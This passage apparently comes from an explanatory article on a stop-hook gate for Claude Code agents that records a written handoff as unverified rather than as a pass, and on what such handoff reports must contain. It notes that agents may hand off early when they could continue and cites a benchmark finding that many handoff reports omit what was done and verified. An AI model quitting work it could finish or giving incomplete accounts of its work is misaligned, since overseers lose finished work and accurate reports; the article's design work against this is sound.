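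A gate can accept a handoff without counting it as a pass. The business could tell the agent to write `HANDOFF.md` if it can't continue, and add these lines to the stop-hook script just before it refuses the work:

```bash
if [ -s "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/HANDOFF.md" ]; then
  echo '{"continue": false, "stopReason": "NOT verified: see HANDOFF.md."}'
  exit 0
fi
```

The script reaches these lines only after a check has failed, so finished work still ends as a pass. If the agent has written the file, Claude Code ends the session and shows the user that the work is unverified. The agent can use the file to stop, but not to obtain a pass. Whoever starts the next session should delete the old file, or the gate will treat that session's first failure as a handoff.

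To discourage early handoffs, the script could accept the file only after the work has failed the check twice. It could also require the file to quote an error message from the session's log. Neither rule proves that the task is impossible, so the business should record how often the person who takes over finds that the agent could have continued.

The instruction should specify what the handoff must contain. A model rated 3,149 of the handoff reports in ImpasseBench and judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all the reports explained what was blocking the agent and what help it needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what it had done, what it had verified and what work remained. No person checked these ratings.

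An agent also needs enough budget left to write the report. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget for this, so a run that hits its spending limit still leaves a written handoff.
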